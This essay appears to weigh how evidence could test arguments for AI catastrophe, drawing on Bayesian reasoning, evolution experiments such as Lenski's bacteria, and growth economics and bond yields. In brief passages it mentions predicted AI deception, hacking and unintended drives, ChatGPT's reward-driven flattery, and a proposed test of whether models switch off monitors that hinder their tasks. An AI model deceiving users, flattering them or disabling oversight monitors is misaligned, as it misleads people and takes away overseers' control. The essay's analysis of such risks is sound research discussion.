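In the 2024 discussion, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if seeing something would raise someone's confidence in a theory, not seeing it has to lower it. In the example, a believer who is 90% confident has a 57% chance of seeing the observation (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3), which would raise their confidence to 95%. They have a 43% chance of not seeing it, which would lower their confidence to 84%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average 90%, the confidence they started with. This rule is sometimes called *conservation of expected evidence*, and it means that nobody can reasonably expect a future observation to raise their confidence on average.

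Turner applied this to MIRI, whose researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If observations such as the success of language models caused that, those observations were more probable on MIRI's theory than on its rivals, and a different course of events would have lowered the researchers' confidence. Their theory therefore made predictions all along, although Turner found that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny this. Duncan Sabien, who has written with Yudkowsky and Soares, instead claims that MIRI's core predictions about current systems are coming true, including deception, hacking and unintended drives. By Turner's rule, years of capable systems without any of these would have counted against MIRI's theory.

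One participant replied that people can also learn without observing anything new, as when a mathematician comes to know a theorem by reasoning. Another listed reasons for having become more worried, such as years of hearing bad arguments for optimism and the failure of their own attempts at a solution. These are also observations, though of researchers instead of machines, and the participant predicted from them that there would still be no clear theory of how to align AI. If that prediction came true, it would count only weakly against Barnett's view, because he expects trial and error to work without such a theory.

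The mathematician's example is sound, because Bayes's theorem assumes that people already know everything their theories imply, and real people have to work it out. But a mathematician can show others the proof. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, an essay that tries to reconstruct how Yudkowsky reasons, complained that Yudkowsky tells outsiders they must do the homework but can't tell them what it is. The commenter added that "science just is publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it".

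The essay's author answered that outsiders can check at least part of it. On this account, Yudkowsky's "deep knowledge" is a compact explanation of why certain past theories succeeded, used mainly to rule things out. An outsider can ask which successful theories it is meant to explain, try to derive them from it, and see whether it rules out a good share of the possibilities in a new problem. Einstein is Yudkowsky's model for this kind of reasoning, but another commenter noted that Einstein spent over a year on a wrong track before general relativity and left it partly because the calculations did not fit Mercury's orbit, so an observation helped him choose among the options his reasoning had left.

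### Ngo asks Yudkowsky for a prediction

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued over the same demand in an online conversation in 2021. Ngo wanted to know why Yudkowsky put so much trust in *expected utility theory*. In this theory, an agent multiplies how much it values each possible outcome of an action by how probable that outcome is, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any system good enough at solving new problems will come to plan roughly like this, whatever its goals. Ngo replied that a theory with such strong implications for future AI ought to have led to some successful predictions about things people can already check.

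Yudkowsky answered that people have usually already made a deep theory's predictions for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, and anyone who hears this says they already knew it. Similarly, he said, expected utility predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo thought that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

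Yudkowsky is right about the logic, since old facts can be excellent evidence, as Mercury's orbit shows. But Ngo is right about people, because someone who already knows the answer is a poor judge of how probable a theory made it. Writing the prediction down beforehand removes the temptation to adjust it. Yudkowsky himself sometimes gives weight to advance predictions. When Ngo asked what the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were evidence for, Yudkowsky gave some credit to a view he associated with "Dario", because Dario seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about GPT-3.

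He also predicted that an AI trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability, as expected utility theory describes, and to divide limited resources between competing plans accordingly. Ngo wanted predictions that had already succeeded, but this one at least concerns systems that researchers can study before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in public comments, some of which are quoted in the log of a later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was judging expected utility by the standard for a theory like Newton's, which led astronomers to the planet Neptune. He said that nobody faults probability theory for never having discovered a planet, and that people should ask whether real AI systems resemble the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the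 abstraction was definite enough to imply anything. He wanted advance predictions because they help to distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

Yudkowsky has elsewhere compared plans for a safe superintelligence to designs for perpetual motion machines, which a physicist can reject without finding the faulty part. He was more careful in the exchange with Ngo, where he said that if this were thermodynamics, he would simply say that the machine can't work, and there would be no debate.

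### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, responded to Ngo's challenge with a prediction about bacteria, and said he had not seen any data on it. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A. Wentworth predicted that if converting back and forth uses up energy, the cell will shut down one of the two reactions, depending on which substance it has more of. More generally, he predicted that biologists can assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable substances into less valuable ones.

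In the simplest case, the prediction rules out a cell that turns A into B and B back into A at the same time while gaining nothing else. Suppose the first reaction uses energy worth *e* and the reverse uses none. The first is worthwhile only if B is worth at least *e* more than A, and the reverse only if A is worth at least as much as B. Both can't be true if *e* is greater than zero.

Wentworth expected exceptions because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and his simple model leaves out the value of doing so. If biologists found a cycle that seemed wasteful, he would expect them to discover that it does something useful. Another commenter worried that this meant no observation could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that expecting a hidden benefit was also a prediction, and that an anomaly without one would be "a very big strike against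 expected utility theory".

That is a real prediction, and Ngo welcomed it, but it is less useful for the dispute over AI. A biologist who has never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to remove waste, so a success would favor Wentworth's theory only slightly. Wentworth himself also distinguishes using resources consistently, which a bacterium can do without a plan, from planning toward outcomes, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

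### When a prediction fails

Wentworth's fallback is an example of a general problem. A theory almost always needs *auxiliary assumptions* to imply an observation, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

When a prediction fails, either the theory or an assumption used with it may be wrong, and astronomers have seen both. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Two mathematicians kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one would have to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, so astronomers tried the same repair and looked for a planet they called Vulcan. They never found it, and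 this time Newton's theory was wrong. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the original failures alone. Astronomers had to test the new prediction that each repair made.

A failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory less if the theory was well established. Suppose a prediction fails if either the theory or one side assumption is false, and that people were independently 95% sure of the assumption. If they were 99.9% sure of the theory, their confidence in it should fall only to 98%, and they should look for a fault in the assumption. If they were 60% sure of the theory, their confidence should fall to 7%. A physicist who sees an engine that seems to beat the limits of thermodynamics is therefore right to search for a hidden source of energy. Ngo and Yudkowsky would react differently to the same failed prediction because they disagree about whether expected utility,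 applied to AI, deserves that kind of confidence.

Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed an example from 2008, when Yudkowsky debated how AI would advance and concentrated on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable and repeats the process. Much of the progress since then came instead from training neural networks with far more computing power. Yudkowsky said that this did not refute his idea, which was about how AI could go much further once it was already very capable. He thought his mistake was to argue about the wrong subject. Ngo thought the difference between that and making a wrong argument was mostly a matter of words. He added that the argument for catastrophe also needs an assumption that no other surprise will make its central idea less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

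Ngo's point seems to me the more important one for anyone outside the debate.

 A theory can survive a surprise that ruins the forecast people drew from it, and governments have to act on the forecast.

A smaller example from the same conversation shows how a forecaster can remove the risk of being wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars, mainly because he thought approval and deployment would be slow. Two months later he replaced "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if", which is compatible with any outcome. Companies now sell driverless rides in several American cities. That refutes the original sentence, but it counts mostly against his assumptions about timing and regulators and only a little against the claim that a superintelligence would be deadly.

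## Evolution as a test case for claims of convergence

Biologists have a similar dispute over whether life would have turned out much the same by almost any route. It once looked as hard to settle as the argument about superintelligence, because life on Earth has only one history. Since the late 1980s, biologists have tested parts of the question with experiments.

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould set out one side in *Wonderful Life* (1989), where he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". His thesis was *contingency*, the idea that what exists today depends on earlier events that did not have to happen.

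Simon Conway Morris, also a paleontologist, takes the opposite view in *Evolution* (2010). He points out that unrelated lineages keep evolving similar traits. Flight evolved at least twice among the dinosaurs related to birds, and a single-celled parasite of worms has come to resemble a tapeworm, with segments and a device for holding on. He thinks something very like a human was inevitable. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review by Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), quotes an earlier book of his: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same claim about AI when they call pathways harder to predict than endpoints.

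### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould thought that nobody could perform the replay. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a small version of it with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one cell. They live in flasks of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive. By the time of the 2018 review, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

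Whether the twelve populations converged depends on what one compares, as the results in the review show.

| What biologists compared | Result in the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness in the experiment's broth | Much higher in all, with small lasting differences |
| Cell size | Larger in all |
| Which genes mutated | Many of the same genes in some or all |
| Exact changes to the DNA | Rarely the same |
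| Mutation rate | Much higher in half |
| Fitness on other foods | Varies considerably |
| Growth on citrate with oxygen present | One population |

The broth has always contained citrate, which could feed far more bacteria than the glucose does. But *E. coli* can't normally use citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists treat this inability as a distinguishing trait of the species. By about generation 31,500, some bacteria in one flask could use it, though barely. After generation 33,000, descendants that used it better became the majority, and the population grew several-fold.

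Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time. If so, bacteria revived from any date should be equally likely to make the change again. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated, in which case bacteria from later dates should be more likely to repeat it.

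*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. In all, Blount replayed evolution from 270 clones, each grown from a single cell. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues 2012) reports that 13 of the clones produced a total of 17 new citrate users, and that all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. This is good evidence for the second explanation. But the change was still far from inevitable by then, since only 8 of the 37 clones from the most favorable branch of the population's family tree repeated it.

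The 2012 paper also identified the final mutation, which duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a gene for taking in citrate next to a genetic switch that stays on when oxygen is present. The earlier mutations had no known effect that researchers could screen for. Only the replays showed that, for more than 10,000 generations, this population had been more likely than its ancestor to evolve the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen.

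Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied why the change took so long. According to the 2018 review's summary of their work, the ability to use citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly. It became a handicap once the bacteria had adapted to glucose, then slightly useful again after further mutations. The same mutation could therefore fail or spread depending on when it occurred, which is path dependence in the strict sense.

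Another laboratory doubted that the change was difficult. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) gave bacteria citrate and little or nothing else to eat. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, and the first mutations took as few as 12 generations. Some of these bacteria belonged to the same strain as Lenski's ancestor and grew in equivalent broth, but the researchers moved them to fresh broth every week instead of every day, so they went hungry for days with only citrate around them. The researchers concluded that the rarity in Lenski's flasks was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) acknowledge that no other population in Lenski's experiment has gained the ability in the 20 years since.

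Both laboratories can be right, because *E. coli* evolves the ability to use citrate readily when it would starve otherwise and very rarely when the ability hardly helps. A forecast that the bacteria will evolve this ability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how strongly the conditions favor it. The same is true of a forecast that training will make AI systems seek power if it leaves out how much the training rewards power.

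Conway Morris accepts that the contingency is real but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes pick up the ability on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. This is a fair point about microbes in general, but it changes the question from whether this population would evolve the ability to whether some microbe somewhere would. If people can broaden the question after seeing the result, hardly any result will count against convergence.

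### Lizards and uncounted failures

Outside the laboratory, the anole lizards of the Caribbean are a standard example of evolution repeating itself. Anoles on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have split into types that suit different parts of the vegetation. Those low on tree trunks have long legs, and those on twigs have short ones. The biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues used DNA to work out the lizards' family tree and found that the types had mostly evolved separately on each island. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, a university news article, mentions tail length as another trait that evolved this way.

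If short legs are an adaptation to narrow perches, lizards that have to live on narrow perches should evolve shorter legs. They did in a field experiment that the 2018 review cites. Biologists can also compare the islands to count the cases where convergence did not occur. Jamaica, for instance, has no anole of the type that lives in grass and bushes on the other three islands.

Failures to converge are usually much harder to count. Saber teeth evolved at least five times in different groups of mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them. Blount and colleagues write in the review that people could just as easily list animals without a counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons and octopuses. Bats were the only native land mammals in New Zealand, where kiwis, flightless parrots and giant snails evolved instead of a set of substitute mammals.

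It can also be unclear what counts as a repeat. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, have converged on a similar way of life but have different anatomy. Both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger.

The review also covered 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that evolved under the same conditions often became similar in overall fitness, but less similar in their other traits and in their genes. Closely related populations were more likely than distant relatives to evolve the same way, probably because they shared so much of their genetics and development. Convergence among close relatives is therefore weaker evidence that an outcome was inevitable from any starting point.

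### Counting the routes to a resistant enzyme

Biologists can sometimes test every direct evolutionary path between two versions of a gene. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. Five mutations together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime, and they could in principle accumulate in 120 different orders. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured how much of the drug it took to stop bacteria with each one. They counted an order as accessible only if every step increased resistance, since natural selection would be very unlikely to spread a mutation that didn't help. By this criterion, only 18 of the 120 orders were accessible.

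Most orders failed because some mutations help only after others. One of the five makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable, and another makes it more stable. The stabilizing mutation does not increase resistance by itself, but when it follows the other one, the dose needed to stop the bacteria rises from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per milliliter. Weinreich and colleagues estimated that evolution would follow one of just two to four orders about half the time, and suggested that replaying the evolution of proteins "might be surprisingly repetitive".

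In this case, the endpoint and much of the route can both be predicted from which steps are improvements. Every combination with fewer than all five mutations can still improve, so populations don't get stuck, and few steps are improvements, so few routes are open. But the researchers chose the endpoint themselves by starting from five mutations they already knew worked well together and leaving out all the others.

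In a later and larger study, *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured the fitness of bacteria carrying nearly all 262,144 possible versions of a short stretch of another gene, in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks, versions that no single mutation could improve, and most of them had low fitness. More than 75% of simulated populations still reached one of the 74 high peaks, but chance largely determined which one. One could therefore usually have predicted that a population would reach high fitness, but rarely which DNA sequence it would end up with.

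Evolution can depend on history and still repeat itself. A study of starving bacteria, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, found a great deal of both repetition and contingency, which it defined as a mutation's benefit depending heavily on earlier mutations. Populations can all go through the same sequence of mutations if they all acquire the earlier ones.

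A critic who measures only one trait can also wrongly rule out an outcome that evolution has reached. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) cites research on the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original COVID-19 virus from that of the Omicron variant. The mutations could have occurred in more than a trillion orders, but none of these orders makes the protein bind more tightly at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, perhaps because selection also favored escape from antibodies or because the virus took a less direct route.

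### Which of these tests AI allows

Lenski's twelve populations can't exchange genes, so a rise in fitness in all of them counts as twelve separate results. AI models are much less independent. Most learn from much of the same internet text by similar methods, and some learn from text that other models wrote. If the results for any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* models provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models provide less information than two independent ones, and so would a thousand.

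GPT-4o, for example, has a fascination with spirals, and S.K. writes that two Claude models, from a different company, share it. The models may have developed it separately, which would be convergence. But one company's training data may have included conversations with the other's model, or both may have learned it from the same older writing. Biologists can often settle such a question with a family tree, but it is harder to settle for AI models because companies seldom publish their training data.

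Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is about AI built with anything like present techniques, so it is relevant if models that share those techniques behave alike. Such similarity would be poor evidence for the broader claim that nearly any way of building a powerful AI leads to unintended goals. To test that claim, researchers would have to deliberately give models different histories and then put them in the same situation. Biologists did this with Lenski's bacteria by moving them from glucose to maltose, another sugar, after 2,000 generations. At first the populations differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but within 1,000 generations they had become much more alike.

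Replays are easier with AI than with most living things. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and they can restart from any copy with different random choices to see whether a behavior appears again. Retraining the largest models this way is expensive, but researchers can do it with small ones. They can also measure abilities and behavior at each stage, as Lenski's laboratory does with fitness.

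The argument for catastrophe mostly lacks a fixed level of description. One odd habit could confirm a claim as broad as "AIs will have goals that nobody intended", while "everyone will die" is too narrow for anything to confirm it in time. A proponent could instead predict that when a monitor gets in the way of their task, most companies' models will switch it off in at least a stated share of trials. Nobody could then broaden the claim after seeing the results, the way Conway Morris did with citrate.

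### Does evolution predict what training produces?

Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution as a direct analogy in their argument for catastrophe. Their first premise is that natural selection favored leaving descendants but produced people with other desires, which had led to descendants in ancient conditions. They illustrate this with ice cream and birth control. Their second premise is that training resembles selection in the way that matters, because it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Their view is closer to Gould's on which goals an AI will have, and to Conway Morris's on where those goals will lead.

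Barnett and colleagues agree that selection and training both adjust parameters step by step toward some objective, but they think the two have little else in common. Natural selection can change only the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns in life. *Gradient descent*, the algorithm that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. Selection is more like writing a learning program and letting it train a network on data the programmer never sees, so the results are hard to predict.

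Barnett and colleagues think that human learning is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is, because both change the connections that produce behavior. They also think that people do get what they train for. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope had made a similar case in 2023, with an extra objection to the ice cream example. He argued that people who had never come across ice cream did not pursue it, and that modern people want it because their brains learned from eating and enjoying it. In his view, this is more like an AI that does something more often after developers reward it for doing so than a trained AI that meets a new situation and turns out to have had a strange goal all along.

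These objections weaken the analogy considerably. Evolution shows that a process that selects by results can produce minds whose aims differ from what it selected for, but not how often gradient descent will do so. Still, adjusting every parameter gives developers less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. The algorithm can change all the weights, but only on the basis of how the model performs on the training tasks. Two settings of the weights that produce identical outputs on every training task get the same score, even if only one would behave well in a new situation. Training finds some settings more easily than others, and nobody has shown that the easier ones to find are the ones people would want.

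Human learning is not an entirely reassuring parallel either. Children start with evolved drives, including a desire for the group's approval, which S.K. attributes to life in tribes. A neural network starts with random weights, although it then learns from a huge amount of human writing. Upbringing may also predict what people condemn better than what they do. S.K. objects that people often break the rules they grew up with, for example about sex outside marriage.

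The two analogies lead to different predictions about current models. If training is like evolution, even people who know exactly what the grader rewarded should often mispredict what a model will pursue in new situations. Training runs that differ only in their random choices might also produce models that score equally well but have different drives. If training is like human learning, developers should be able to trace bad behavior to the data or the rewards, and changing those should change the behavior as expected, even in situations that training did not cover.

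ChatGPT's flattery fits the second set of predictions fairly well. It broke OpenAI's written rules, but S.K. points out that the training reward favored it. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, relied more on tasks with checkable answers and on the model's critiques of its own work. S.K. cites a benchmark on which Kimi K2 was the least sycophantic model and the runner-up was sycophantic more than twice as often. However, Kimi K2 tested itself on that benchmark.

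Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that OpenAI's training produced the behavior it rewarded. But that behavior wasn't what OpenAI wanted, which is the problem that the argument from proxies describes. Predictable training is reassuring only if developers can work out what to reward. The spirals are harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because no known reward favored them.

A better test would borrow from Blount's replays. Researchers could train the same model several times with different random choices and give both sides the data and the grading rules. Before anyone runs the copies, each side would write down how it expects them to behave in situations left out of training and how much it expects them to differ from one another.

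## Economics: equilibria, lock-in and market prices

The economist Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth predicts both where an economy is heading and how fast it will get there. In the model, a country saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in capital, such as machines and buildings. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, but machines still wear out and new workers still need them. Capital per worker therefore grows until saving is only just enough to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers. At this point, which economists call the *steady state*, output per worker grows only as fast as technology improves. A country that starts with too much capital per worker falls to the same level, so Sober would call the steady state a global equilibrium.

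The speed follows from the same assumptions. Let *a* be capital's share of national income, about one third, and let *n*, *g* and *d* be the yearly rates of population growth, technical progress and depreciation. In the steady state, yearly investment per unit of capital equals *n* + *g* + *d*. If a country has 1% less capital than that, each unit produces (1 − *a*)% more output, so investment per unit is higher in the same proportion. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of (1 − *a*)(*n* + *g* + *d*). If *n* + *g* + *d* is 6%, the rate is 4% a year, and a country closes half the gap in about 17 years.

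Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, tested the model on data from up to 98 countries between 1960 and 1985. As Solow predicted, countries that saved more were richer, and countries with faster population growth were poorer. But both effects were too large. In a sample of 75 countries with better data, their size implied that capital earned 59% of national income. Mankiw and his coauthors concluded that the model left out *human capital*, the skills people acquire through education, and added a rough measure of it based on secondary school enrollment. With this measure included, the effects were about the right size.

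This repair also changed the predicted speed. If human capital earns another third of income, returns diminish more slowly, and the gap closes at only (1 − 2/3) × 6%, or 2% a year. Among countries with similar saving, schooling and population growth, the measured rate was between 1.4% and 2.0%. Lakatos would have approved, because a change made to fix one failure also explained something else. Other economists had already reported rates near 2%, however, so this was not strictly a new prediction.

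Both versions of the theory predict that every country approaches a steady state, so that prediction could not distinguish between them. It was also hard to refute. Poor countries in the full sample had not grown faster than rich ones, but a defender could correctly reply that each country has its own steady state, and a country that saves little has a low one. The rate of approach was much more informative. After 25 years, a country should have 37% of its original gap left if Solow's first version is right and 61% if the revised one is. In the simplest rival theories, where returns to capital do not diminish, there is no reason for the gap to shrink.

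Later research has made the match look less close. Mankiw and colleagues warned that lasting differences in technology between countries would make convergence look slower than it is. Some economists who allowed for such differences found rates of up to 10% a year, faster than even Solow's first version predicts. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You reported in 2021 that the gap between poor and rich countries, unadjusted for saving or schooling, widened by about 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 but narrowed by about 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015, a rate that would halve it in about a century.

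Economists could have this argument because Solow's theory implied a number. Bostrom claims that agents become more likely to seek power as their intelligence grows, but he doesn't say how much more likely, so a small increase and a large one would fit his claim equally well.

### When early accidents pick the winner

Solow's result depends on diminishing returns. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the opposite case, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or B. They also like to have what other people have, and a lead of six users is enough to outweigh anyone's own taste. At first each buyer follows their own taste, so the lead rises or falls at random. Once either technology is six users ahead, every later buyer chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 36 buyers on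 average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

As with Page's Cascade urn, we can safely predict that the process will lock in, but we can't predict at the start which technology will win. Arthur added that the winner may be the worse technology, because the loser might have improved more if people had adopted it.

Paul David had told the best-known story of this kind in 1985. On his account, the QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s, when its inventor arranged the letters to keep the typebars from jamming. Better machines soon removed the problem, but typists had already learned the layout, so offices bought machines that had it, and that gave more people a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it, even though in US Navy experiments from the 1940s that David cited, typists' extra speed repaid the cost of retraining them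 within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in 1990. They found the Navy's study badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had helped to run it. In a government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. After that they improved less than QWERTY typists who got the same amount of extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events can decide which standard wins, but they doubt that people stay with a much worse one when somebody could make money by helping them switch.

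That argument works only if people notice the fault and can still switch, so it offers little comfort about a mistake that kills everyone. Skeptics can draw a better argument from Arthur's model, which gives reason to think that early choices about how to build AI could determine whether it ends in catastrophe. If one safe way of training models became standard early, increasing returns could keep it standard. A proponent can answer that all the available ways of building AI may lead to catastrophe, just as QWERTY and Dvorak are both keyboards. The model cannot settle this, because its users have to specify the options and how they differ beforehand.

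### Nordhaus looks for a singularity

Economists have also looked for signs of AI in the economy as a whole. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus asked whether growth is about to accelerate sharply because computers are taking over more of the work. He built a model of such a *singularity* and derived signs that should appear in economic data as it approaches.

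The model depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labor is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises and growth speeds up, even though the pace of invention never changes. If it is below 1, work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck, and capital's share falls.

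Capital's income rises slowly at first relative to labor's. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labor, the ratio of the two incomes grows as the effective amount of capital to the power 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2, so capital has to become 32 times as plentiful to double the ratio. A singularity of this kind would therefore be visible in the statistics over a long period. Nordhaus found only two of the six signs of one.

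| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did it hold? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital grows relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, slowly |
| Wages grow faster | No |

The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the tests and reports that they suggested there would be no singularity before 2100.

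Some American figures have since moved toward one. Output per hour has grown by around 2% a year since the end of 2019, up from about 1.5% in the dozen years before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of income in nonfarm business at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Investment in computers has become very large. But the economy as a whole is still growing at an ordinary rate. The economist Basil Halperin put it at 2% or 3% a year in a March 2026 podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

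Productivity statistics may also lag. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "J-curve" that general-purpose technologies can follow. Companies first spend heavily on reorganizing, most of which statisticians don't count as investment, and the measured gains come later. A few years of ordinary productivity growth are therefore weak evidence against a coming acceleration.

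Nordhaus's tests are weaker still as evidence against Yudkowsky, who does not expect an acceleration that statisticians would have time to record. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main expectation that the economy will keep growing by 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The tests bear much more directly on the views of people such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one.

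### What expected extinction would do to interest rates

Unlike growth statistics, which describe the recent past, the price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction would push up the *real interest rate*, the return lenders receive after inflation.

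Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar of spending now for 1 + *r* dollars next year. They value next year's money less because they are impatient and because they may not be alive to spend it. Call that yearly discount *p*. If their spending grows by *g* a year, they will also be richer, and an extra dollar means less to a richer person. The number *h* measures how quickly it loses value, and can be read as a dislike of uneven consumption. People will lend only if the interest makes up for both discounts, so

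*r* = *p* + *hg*.

With an impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and an *h* of 1, spending growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, which was not far from the level in rich countries in 2023. If growth jumps to 30%, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 10% chance of extinction every year, *p* rises to 11% and the rate to 12%. Economists usually put *h* somewhere between 0.5 and 5, so 30% growth could imply a rate anywhere from 16%, which would already be extraordinary, to 151%.

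These examples assume that investors are sure of the growth or the yearly risk. More realistically, they might assign an overall probability *P* to extinction before a bond matures in *T* years. The rule then adds about −ln(1 − *P*)/*T* to the bond's yearly yield.

| Chance of extinction before the bond is due | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
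| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A chance of boundless prosperity would have much the same effect on interest rates as an equal chance of extinction, because an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to people who already had everything. Interest rates are therefore evidence about whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon, but they barely help us tell whether investors expect that transformation to be good or fatal, since the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

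Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the rule, using survey forecasts from 89 countries and the yields of inflation-linked bonds. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected more growth. In the January 2023 forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

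### Bond yields after ChatGPT

Real yields on US bonds have since risen. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), published by Reuters in August, reported that the 30-year real yield was around 3%, close to an 18-year high. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, the 10-year real yield had risen by 1.06 points in a year to reach 2.91% on December 2. By the table above, investors would have caused a rise of almost exactly that size if they had gone from ignoring extinction to seeing a 10% chance of it within ten years. Expecting growth to be one point higher would have had the same effect if *h* is 1.

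Bond yields may also have risen for more mundane reasons. Technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and they have to offer higher yields to find enough buyers. The US government was borrowing about 6% of national output. Krugman (2026), in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, guessed that the AI investment boom was the main cause and that the war with Iran had reinforced its effect. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, instead attributed the rise to traders' growing confidence that years of weak growth are over.

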